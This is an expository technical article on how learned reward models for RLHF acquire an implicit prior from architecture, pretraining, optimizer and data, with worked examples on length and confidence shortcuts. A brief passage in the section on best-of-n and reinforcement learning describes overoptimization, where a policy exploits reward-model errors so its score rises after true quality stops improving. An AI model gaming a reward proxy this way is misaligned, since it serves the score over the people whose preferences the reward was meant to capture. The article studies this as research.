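# Neural network inductive biases as the implicit prior of learned reward models

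## Reward models, and what it means for one to have a prior

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. People compare responses, and training adjusts the network until the responses they preferred tend to get higher scores. The score can then replace human judgment where asking a person every time would be too slow, especially in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT in 2022.

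Human comparisons cover very little of what a language model can write, but the reward model also scores the rest. Those scores depend on things the labellers did not judge, such as the network's design and its pretraining text. Statisticians use the term "prior" for the assumptions that fill in what data leave open. Some methods for learning rewards require the designer to specify a prior explicitly. The usual method for training a reward model does not, so factors such as network design and pretraining serve as an implicit prior.

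### From comparisons to a score

The starting point is a language model that has already learned to predict text, known as the base model. As it processes a text, a language model turns it into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation, and a final layer converts that list into predictions of the next word fragment. To build a reward model, engineers remove the final layer and put a much smaller one in its place, with one weight for each number in the list. In the notation of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

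$$r(x,y) = \langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{h}_{x,y} \rangle,$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation of prompt and response together and $\mathbf{u}$ is the list of weights. The operation is plain multiplication and addition. Training adjusts $\mathbf{u}$ and also the network underneath that produces $\mathbf{h}$.

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set the weights in $\mathbf{u}$ at random and took all the others from the language model because, they argued, a reward model needs to understand language. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did the same but started from a model already fine-tuned to write summaries. So before training on human comparisons, nearly all of the reward model's weights come from language modelling.

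Razin and colleagues call this design an explicit reward model. They contrast it with an implicit reward model, which has no scoring layer and computes the reward from the probabilities that a language model $\pi$ gives to a response, as $\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model and $\beta$ is a fixed coefficient. "Implicit" here describes how the model computes the score and is unrelated to the implicit prior, which both designs have.

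The training signal rests on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the modern form by writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$. The probability then becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. With $y^+$ for the response that the labeller chose and $y^-$ for the one the labeller rejected, the Bradley-Terry loss is

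$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

If both responses get the same score, the predicted probability is one half and the loss for that pair is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

This formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. One can therefore add any amount $C(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt, and a different amount for every prompt, without changing the loss, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. A score of 3 means nothing by itself, and the loss gives no basis for comparing the score of a poem with the score of a tax calculation. The InstructGPT team shifted all scores by one constant so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but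 this still leaves the offset for each individual prompt arbitrary. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine the scores of several models, so they fixed these offsets by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The arbitrary offsets don't affect the ranking of responses to a single prompt.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes a reward model with 6 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs. The training set held 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine responses to rank, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In cross-validation, such models predicted the choices of the labellers whose rankings they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one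 another 72.6% of the time, so there was little left to gain on prompts like those in the training set.

*CDRRM* (2026), a paper on automatically written scoring criteria, describes a shift towards generative reward models, which write a critique or a chain of reasoning before they judge. Lambert still treats the Bradley-Terry model with a linear layer as the most common type of reward model.

### Two ways of using the score

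The simpler use is best-of-$n$ selection. A language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Neither model's parameters change. Lambert notes that providers often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chat products, which use extra computation per query.

The other use is reinforcement learning. Here the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, receives their scores as rewards and changes its parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left to itself this can carry the policy a long way from the text it used to write, so developers subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The policy $\pi$ then maximizes

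$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use some version of it. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including it: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model trained.

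KL divergence also puts the two procedures on a common scale. Best-of-$n$ moves the distribution of responses by at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to about 1.8 for 16 samples and 3.2 for 64, so even a large number of samples stays fairly near the original policy. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. Its ideal solution, which Lambert derives, is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

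The free amount $C(x)$ cancels out of this expression, so it does no harm here. An error in the score of one response does change the odds. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of that response against a correctly scored one rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move to exploit such errors, but as Eisenstein and colleagues observe, it does not correct them. It also does not guarantee that the reward model's inputs resemble its training data, since labellers often compared responses from models other than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Both procedures favour responses with high reward model scores, even when those scores are mistaken. Taken far enough, they lead to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving.

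### Reward learning with a written prior

A Bayesian treats the true reward function as an unknown and spreads belief over the candidates. The prior $P(R)$ is the probability of each candidate $R$ before any data arrive. The likelihood $P(D|R)$ is the probability of the observed data $D$ if $R$ were the true reward. Their product, rescaled so that the total comes to one, is the posterior:

$$P(R|D) \propto P(D|R)\,P(R).$$

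*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied Bayesian inference to the problem of working out what an expert wants from what the expert does. In its model, the expert picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha\, Q^*(s,a,R))$, where $Q^*$ is the total future reward the expert can expect after that action under reward function $R$, and $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the expert's competence. The paper starts with a four-state example in which at least three reasonable reward functions explain the same behaviour, each with its high value at a different state. Observing this behaviour cannot show which of the three is correct, so the designer has to specify a prior over reward functions.

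Ramachandran and Amir proposed several priors to suit what a designer expects of the rewards. A designer with no opinion can use a uniform prior. One who expects most states to have negligible rewards can use a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, both of which concentrate near zero, and one who expects a few goal states among many low-reward states can use a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends. For simulated adventure games, they used the Ising model, from the physics of magnets, because they expected neighbouring states to have related rewards. With this prior, the method recovered the true rewards significantly better than with the uninformed ones.

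They also proved that an older algorithm by Ng and Russell, which has no explicit prior, implicitly uses one when the expert acts optimally and the whole policy is known. In that case, its rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the policy selects exactly the reward function that a Bayesian with a Laplacian prior would consider most probable.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a different kind of evidence, a reward function that a designer has written by hand. In its example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava, which she never considered. The paper treats her reward as an observation about what she wants. The likelihood of her writing a given reward depends on how well the resulting behaviour would serve her true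 aims on the maps she tested. Those maps contain no lava, so her choice is equally likely under every possible lava penalty, and the posterior over that penalty is the same as the prior. The robot then plans for the worst case among reward functions sampled from the posterior, and so it avoids the lava.

One variant of the experiment comes close to an ordinary reward model. The robot sees each patch of ground only as 50 numbers, and a linear regression on 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target supplies the reward. The samples contain no lava, so the regression gives it a value that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call arbitrary, and a robot that takes this value literally is likely to drive into the lava. The robot that reasoned about other rewards consistent with the training maps stayed out. However, planning for the worst case also steers a robot away from unfamiliar things that are good.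 The method also depends on a prior that gives some weight to the true reward, or to something near it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only linear rewards, and if the robot saw terrain as raw colour values, probably no linear function of those values would express what Alice wants.

In all these cases the prior is explicit, because the designer states it before seeing data and anyone can read it and object to it. A recent related approach uses rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for scoring responses. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes general principles as defining a prior over such criteria. This makes only part of the prior explicit, because someone or something still has to judge how well a response meets each criterion. When a language model does the scoring, its own biases are not written down.

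### Two rewards that fit the same data

Suppose that labellers compare answers to factual questions, and that in every pair the answer they choose is correct and confident in tone, while the one they reject is wrong and hesitant. Take two candidate reward functions. $R_A$ gives +1 to a correct answer and −1 to a wrong one. $R_B$ gives +1 to a confident answer and −1 to a hesitant one. On every training pair both put the chosen answer ahead by 2 points, so both give each observed choice a probability of 0.88. Their likelihoods are equal, and Bayes' rule reduces to

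$$\frac{P(R_A|D)}{P(R_B|D)} = \frac{P(D|R_A)}{P(D|R_B)} \cdot \frac{P(R_A)}{P(R_B)} = 1 \cdot \frac{P(R_A)}{P(R_B)}.$$

The posterior odds are the prior odds. A thousand more pairs of the same kind, or a million, would not move them.

A new pair has one answer that is correct but hesitant and another that is wrong but confident. $R_A$ scores the correct answer 2 points higher than the wrong one, and $R_B$ scores it 2 points lower. Someone who began with odds of three to one in favour of $R_A$ should expect labellers to choose the correct answer with probability 0.69. Someone who began with the opposite odds should expect a probability of 0.31. Both have seen the same data and calculated correctly, so their predictions differ only because their priors do. The million earlier pairs could not separate $R_A$ from $R_B$, but a single labelled pair of the new kind could: if the labeller chose the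 correct answer, the odds would shift towards $R_A$ by a factor of about 7.4.

A reward model is a single function, not a probability distribution over the two candidates, and it may well be a blend of them, $wR_A + (1-w)R_B$. Every such blend gives the same scores on the training pairs and so has the same Bradley-Terry loss. On the new pair, the correct answer's lead is $4w - 2$ points, which falls from 2 at $w = 1$ to $-2$ at $w = 0$. Unlike the free amount $C(x)$, the value of $w$ can change which answer scores higher. Training data leaves real reward models undetermined in this way too. Eisenstein and colleagues trained sets of them that were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons but diverged on other text, a situation known as underspecification.

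Nobody who trains an ordinary reward model chooses $w$. According to Lambert, most reward models have no regularization beyond the standard loss, so the formula has no term where a designer could express a preference for correctness over confidence. Training still produces some value of $w$, and the network gives the new pair a definite score. The implicit prior is the preference among reward functions that produces this score. The term is partly an analogy, since nobody has written down a distribution and the network need not perform anything like Bayes' rule, but the preference it names does affect the score.

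A reward model's prior may come from four sources. The first is the network's architecture and random initialization, which make some functions, often simple ones, easier to reach than others. The second is the optimizer, which changes the parameters step by step and stops at one solution among many. The third is pretraining, which gives the reward model its concepts and perhaps some of its values before it is trained on any comparisons. The fourth is accidental regularities in the comparisons themselves, such as a confident tone that happens to accompany every correct answer.

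## How training chooses among reward functions that fit the same data

Training a reward model changes the weights that determine which function it computes. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Training can therefore favour some reward functions even when every candidate fits the comparisons equally well. Researchers have studied this mostly on small classifiers that start from random weights, so their results are an indirect guide to reward models. A linear scoring layer trained on fixed features is closer to a reward model and has an exact solution.

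### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, describe a network as a map $\mathcal{M}$ that assigns to each setting of the weights $\theta$ the function those weights compute. Drawing the weights at random, for example from the Gaussian distribution that engineers use to initialize a network, gives every function $f$ a probability:

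$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta) = f]\; P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

Here $P_{\text{par}}$ is the distribution of the weights, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a model has two weights and outputs "yes" if both are positive and "no" otherwise. If each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, the function that always outputs "no" has probability 3/4 and the one that always outputs "yes" has probability 1/4, even though nobody chose to favour "no".

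If we discard every draw that gets an example in the training set $D$ wrong, each remaining function $f$ has probability $P(f)/P(D)$, where $P(D)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit. This is the Bayesian posterior with $P(f)$ as the prior. For two functions that both fit, the posterior odds equal the prior odds, as they did for the rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$.

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured $P(f)$ for a small network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. If all were equally likely, even ten billion random draws would almost certainly contain no function twice. In samples of up to that size, some functions appeared many times. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common function has a probability proportional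 to $1/n$. Extended to all the functions, the law implies that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though no sample could reach the rarest functions.

The common functions were simple ones. To measure this, the researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and calculated how far a standard method could compress it. A result from algorithmic information theory predicts the pattern,

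$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. The theory does not prove that a given network has such a bias, only that any bias should take this form. A check on a larger convolutional network, which labelled 1,000 photographs, found a similar link between probability and simplicity.

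A bias towards simple functions helps when the true function is simple, but the same small network generalized poorly when it had to learn complex functions. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems are suspect, because they probably rely on superficial features that work only in the training setting. Reward learning is open to this objection because "longer answers are better" has a much shorter description than any account of what makes an answer correct.

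### Comparing gradient descent with random sampling

Large networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), not by drawing weights at random until some of them fit. SGD takes a small batch of examples, calculates which small change in the weights would reduce the loss on that batch, makes the change and repeats. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples nearly uniformly from the weights that fit the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption.

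In their main experiment, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to sort images of handwritten digits into even and odd. The network trained on 10,000 images and labelled 100 others. The researchers identified each function by its labels on those 100 images, so about $10^{30}$ different functions could fit the training set perfectly. They trained the network from a million random starting points, stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

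They could not estimate the Bayesian posterior by counting, because random weights almost never classify 10,000 images correctly. Instead, they used the fact that the outputs of a randomly initialized network approach a Gaussian process as its layers grow towards infinite width. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and they could draw posterior samples from it directly. They drew a million samples and turned each into a set of labels.

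The SGD runs and the posterior samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the runs and 99.96% of the samples. For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average function that fit the data had a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, with a recurrent network on film reviews, and with four other optimizers, including Adam. They concluded that most of the inductive bias is present before training starts.

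If that is right, changing the prior should change what the network learns. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) returned to the seven-input functions with a type of network whose preference for simple functions weakens as its initial weights get larger. They trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the rest. Networks with larger initial weights learned more complex functions and made many more errors on simple targets. Multiplying the measured prior by an estimated likelihood predicted the main trends in the complexity of the learned functions. However, larger initial weights also change where SGD starts, so the experiment did not change the prior alone.

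Results for finite networks are more mixed. In guess and check, researchers draw random weights until some fit the training data, which samples the posterior without the infinite-width approximation. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found that making a network wider improved the results of SGD but left those of randomly sampled networks mostly unchanged. They attributed the difference to SGD. In *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite. At a low training loss, the kinds of network that fill most of the weight space generally did better on new data than those SGD reached.

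Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples and that Yang and colleagues had used far more. They tested training sets of sizes in between, on networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and used a counting method from statistical physics to find the accuracy of a typical network that fit the data. With 30 handwritten training digits, that accuracy was 28.5% for their basic network, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 digits, it was 75.0%, compared with 88.5% for gradient descent. The gap shrank in most of their comparisons as the training set grew, but it never closed on the digits.

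Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified setting in which the model is a product of weight matrices. They proved that as the matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. With linear layers and suitable scaling, guess and check approaches perfect generalization as the number of layers grows. Gradient descent did well in both of their experiments.

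Architecture accounts for much of the bias in these small networks, and the optimizer adds to it by an amount that depends on width, depth and the quantity of data. Reward models are very wide, are trained on many comparisons and start from pretrained weights, so it is hard to say how much of their bias would come from each source.

### A scoring layer on fixed features

Suppose training changes only the scoring weights $\mathbf{u}$ and keeps the representation $\mathbf{h}$ fixed. For each training pair, let $\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{h}_{x,y^+} - \mathbf{h}_{x,y^-}$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The chosen response then scores $\langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{d}\rangle$ higher than the rejected one, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes ordinary logistic regression on these differences.

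Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent ends up on such a problem when the data are separable, which here means that some $\mathbf{u}$ ranks every training pair correctly. The loss then has no minimum, because doubling such a $\mathbf{u}$ always lowers it further. The weights grow without limit, but their direction settles down. After $t$ steps,

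$$\mathbf{u}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{u}} \log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{u}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{u}} \|\mathbf{u}\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{d}_i \rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every pair } i,$$

where the remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ is the shortest list of weights that gives every chosen response a lead of at least 1. Its direction is called the maximum-margin solution because, among all weight vectors of equal length, it makes the smallest lead as large as possible.

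This happens because a pair with a large lead $m$ contributes a term roughly proportional to $e^{-m}$ to the gradient of the loss. As the weights grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest leads, so they alone determine the final direction of the weights. This limit doesn't depend on the starting point or the step size, provided that the step size is small enough. The theorem applies to models without a constant term. Reward models don't need one, because any constant added to both scores cancels in the difference.

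Take a reward model with two features, quality and length. In every training pair the chosen response is better by 1 on quality and by 3 on length, so $\mathbf{d} = (1, 3)$. The shortest $\mathbf{u}$ that gives a lead of 1 is

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}} = \frac{\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2} = \frac{(1,3)}{10} = (0.1,\ 0.3).$$

The weights $(1, 0)$, which ignore length, would also give a lead of 1, but their squared norm is 1, compared with 0.1 for $(0.1, 0.3)$. Suppose one of two new responses is better by 1 on quality but shorter by 1. The model scores it $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$ relative to the other, so the better response gets the lower score.

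The result depends on the units of length. Divide the length feature by 3, so that the training difference becomes $(1, 1)$. The solution is now $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the new response differs from its rival by $(1, -1/3)$, which puts it ahead by 0.33. The responses and the labels are the same as before, and so is the set of reward functions that the scoring layer can express. More generally, if one multiplies the length feature by $c$, the better but shorter response leads by

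$$\frac{1 - 3c^2}{1 + 9c^2},$$

which is positive only when $c$ is below about 0.58.

An explicit Bayesian prior can produce the same effect. If both weights have Gaussian priors centred on zero with equal variances, the most probable weights that give a lead of at least 1 are those with the smallest norm, which is the solution above. Multiplying the length feature by $c$ is equivalent to keeping the feature unchanged and multiplying the prior variance of its weight by $c^2$. The representation therefore acts as the prior for a scoring layer on fixed features. When features occur together, one that varies widely in the representation accounts for a large share of the learned reward difference. In a reward model, pretraining sets most of the feature scales.

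As with $R_A$ and $R_B$, a single informative comparison can override this preference. If we return to the original units and add one pair in which the labeller chose the response that was better by 1 and shorter by 1, the shortest weight vector that gives both kinds of pair a lead of 1 is $(1, 0)$. Length then no longer affects the reward. Extra copies of the first pair would only slow the approach to that limit.

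Real labellers contradict one another, and if no $\mathbf{u}$ can satisfy all their comparisons, the loss may have a minimum at finite weights. In most reward models, the representation also changes during training. Soudry and colleagues could extend their theorem only to special cases of deep networks, such as one in which the last hidden layer stops changing. A convolutional network they trained on photographs still behaved much as the theory suggests. Between passes 50 and 4,000 through the data, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. As the weights grew, the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes. In the example above, the better but shorter response likewise falls further behind as training continues, even though there is no new evidence about it.

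### The optimizer and the stopping time

Training approaches this limit very slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, while the error in the direction of the weights shrinks only as $1/\log t$ on typical data. A model with a tiny training loss can therefore still reflect its initial weights.

In the quality-and-length example, training might start from the weights $(0.6, -0.2)$, which score both responses in each training pair equally. Every gradient step adds some multiple of $(1, 3)$, so when the chosen response in each training pair leads by $k$ points, the weights are $(0.6, -0.2) + k\,(0.1, 0.3)$. The better but shorter response then leads the worse but longer one by $0.8 - 0.2k$. Training past $k = 4$ reverses this ranking, although by that point the model already gives each training choice a probability of 0.98 and the loss is only 0.018.

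The choice of optimizer also matters. Adam, a very common optimizer in deep learning, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so all the weights tend to move at similar speeds. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that in linear logistic regression this leads to the maximum-margin solution that minimizes the largest single weight, rather than the sum of the squared weights as in gradient descent. In the example, Adam gives $(0.25, 0.25)$ instead of $(0.1, 0.3)$, so the two new responses tie.

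The table below gives the lead of the better but shorter response for several scalings of the length feature. The training pairs have a lead of 1 at every scaling.

| Length feature multiplied by | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.30 | −0.14 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| 1/3 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

At a scaling of 0.8, the two optimizers rank the responses in opposite orders, even though both use the same data and features and fit the comparisons perfectly.

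Even this description of Adam holds only for part of a run. Practical versions include a small constant $\epsilon$, by default $10^{-8}$ in PyTorch, to prevent division by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than $\epsilon$, Adam's steps become ordinary gradient steps. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) calculated in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that, when $\epsilon$ is small and each step uses the whole dataset, the model first comes close to Adam's own solution and only much later moves towards the one that gradient descent would find. The number of steps needed for the second stage grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$ if the step size shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and exponentially in $1/\epsilon$ if it shrinks as $1/t$. With the length feature scaled by 0.8, the ranking of the two responses would eventually reverse, but a run of realistic length might end before it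 does.

Batching can also affect which solution Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the gradient-descent solution when it processes one example at a time. For general datasets, the paper's analysis indicates that this version of Adam minimizes a measure of size that depends on the data.

### The dispute over the word "prior"

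If training samples from a Bayesian posterior, researchers could study a reward model's prior before collecting any comparisons and use Bayes' rule to predict what the model will learn. Otherwise, the prior is at best a rough guide, and researchers have to examine the training procedure.

Apart from the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, the best support for the Bayesian reading comes from theory. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows that gradient descent with added random noise and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, samples from an exact posterior if run for long enough. The prior is Gaussian, and its variance is the strength of the noise divided by the strength of the decay. The noise in ordinary SGD lacks this convenient form. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) modelled the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous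 material and concluded that it settles locally into a modified posterior that accounts for the regions SGD can reach.

*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) goes further and rewrites every SGD step as a Bayesian update. The update starts with a Gaussian belief centred on the current weights and treats the local slope of the loss as evidence. SGD moves the weights exactly to the centre of the updated belief. The covariance of the Gaussian determines the relative size of the steps in different directions, which fits the finding that rescaling a feature changes the prior. But the covariance stays the same after every update, so the belief never becomes more certain, however much data arrives. The identity is correct, but it gives little reason to think that the final network represents what a Bayesian would believe.

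Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that training real networks probably does not sample from the posterior. They note that even the noisy procedure that does so in principle would take unrealistically long. They endorse the weaker claim that training ends in a given low-loss region with a probability proportional to that region's share of the prior. Within a region, SGD need not approximate Bayesian sampling. They also suggest that Adam partly cancels the architecture's bias toward simple functions, which might explain why it often generalizes worse than SGD.

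The effects of training settings are hard to fit into a strict Bayesian account. A posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so batch size should make no difference. But when Mingard and colleagues trained with Adam on the digits, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then reduced it to 2.14%. They call these second-order effects, which is reasonable when the probabilities vary over dozens of orders of magnitude. In a reward model, though, equally small differences could decide which of two responses gets the higher reward.

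The optimizer and its settings can be treated as part of the prior for gradient descent on fixed features, where the bias toward small weights is the same for every dataset. This works less well for Adam on single examples, because its bias depends on the data and a prior has to exist before the data.

Noisy labels further weaken the evidence that the optimizer behaves like Bayesian sampling. When Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels, the functions that both methods found covered 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the optimizer's runs. The average test error was 13.4% for the optimizer and 5.80% for the posterior. Human preferences are noisy too, and InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed. The comparison is imperfect because Mingard's networks trained until they had memorized the wrong labels, while InstructGPT's reward models did not fit all of theirs. Still,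 the optimizer agrees most closely with Bayesian sampling on data much cleaner than the preference data used to train reward models.

The Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues used treats the features as fixed, but training a whole reward model can change them, which is called feature learning. In the quality-and-length example, this would be like letting $c$ vary during training. If the comparisons led the network to shrink its length feature from full scale to a third, the ranking of the two new responses would flip. No fixed prior over the scoring weights alone can describe this change, but a prior over all the weights can. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* demonstrates this with noisy gradient descent, which samples a posterior over both the weights that form the features and the weights that combine them.

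Training returns one function rather than a posterior distribution over many. In the two-feature example, suppose each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1, and the training pairs have fixed their own lead at exactly 2 points. The lead of the better but shorter response then has a posterior mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.26, so the posterior probability that this response deserves the higher score is 0.38. Gradient descent from zero weights returns only the posterior mean, −0.4.

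Gradient descent can reproduce the whole posterior distribution, but only over many runs. Each run starts from weights drawn from the prior. Runs that start with a lead of 2 or more are discarded, and the rest stop when their lead reaches 2. Training changes the weights only along the direction $(1, 3)$ and leaves the other component unchanged, so the final scores vary across runs exactly as the posterior does. Each trained model is therefore one sample from the posterior, and its score for the new response doesn't show how much other samples would differ. Longer training also makes more runs agree on which response scores higher. At a training lead of 10 points, the mean for the new response has fallen to −2 while the spread is still 1.26. About 94% of runs then score the better response lower, although the better response was never the shorter one in the training comparisons.

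## What reward models output on inputs unlike their training data

In the quality-and-length example, the new response combined familiar features in an unfamiliar way. Reward models also have to score inputs much further from their training data, such as a reply in a language no labeller read, a proof harder than any the labellers checked, or a string no person would write. Researchers call these out-of-distribution inputs. Two lines of work on how neural networks handle them appear to conflict. In one, the output keeps changing at a steady rate as the input moves away from the training data, while in the other it approaches a constant.

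### Growth along a straight line

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied feedforward networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Any such network computes a function made of linear pieces, so it must become linear somewhere far from the data. They found that this happens almost as soon as the training range ends. They trained networks on curved functions and followed the predictions outward from the origin. Beyond the training data, a straight line fitted the predictions with an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

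They also proved a version of this result. For any direction $\mathbf{v}$ and any step $h > 0$,

$$\frac{f((t+h)\mathbf{v}) - f(t\mathbf{v})}{h} \;\to\; \beta_{\mathbf{v}} \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

and the distance from the limit shrinks at a rate of $1/t$. The slope $\beta_{\mathbf{v}}$ depends on the training data and on the direction. The proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared loss, in an idealized limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments, the same pattern appeared at other depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes.

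A network that behaves like this cannot follow a function that keeps curving, and the trained networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well only when the training data covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when the researchers held one input dimension constant or restricted some dimensions to one sign. Xu and colleagues connect this with spurious correlations. If every photograph of a camel also shows a desert, the training data lacks some combinations of features, and the network may extrapolate wrongly. A reward model's training comparisons have the same kind of gap if the correct answer is always the confident one.

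The choice of activation function also acts as a prior on how a network extrapolates. Networks with tanh activations, which level off at both ends, extrapolated well when the target was a tanh function, but not when it was another function.

### Drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks with high-dimensional inputs, mostly images. They compared the networks' predictions with the optimal constant, the single output that would minimize the average training loss if the network ignored its input. For an ordinary classifier, this constant is the frequency of each label in the training set.

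They trained networks on eight datasets. Seven contained images: two general collections (CIFAR10 and ImageNet), household objects, faces, skin lesions, and two sets of living and non-living things. The eighth contained Amazon product reviews. The test inputs differed from the training inputs through changes such as added blur, sketches in place of photographs, patients from other countries, or different reviewers. To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and recorded its average confidence on the test inputs. A value of 0.5 means it could not tell them apart, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. The predictions moved closer to the optimal constant as this value rose, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers.

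Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the size of the internal representations. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds bias terms, which are the same for every input. Representations of training inputs lie mostly in the few directions that the weights amplify. Representations of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. Near the end of the network, the bias terms largely determine the output. When the researchers set a late representation to zero, the network's output was close to the optimal constant.

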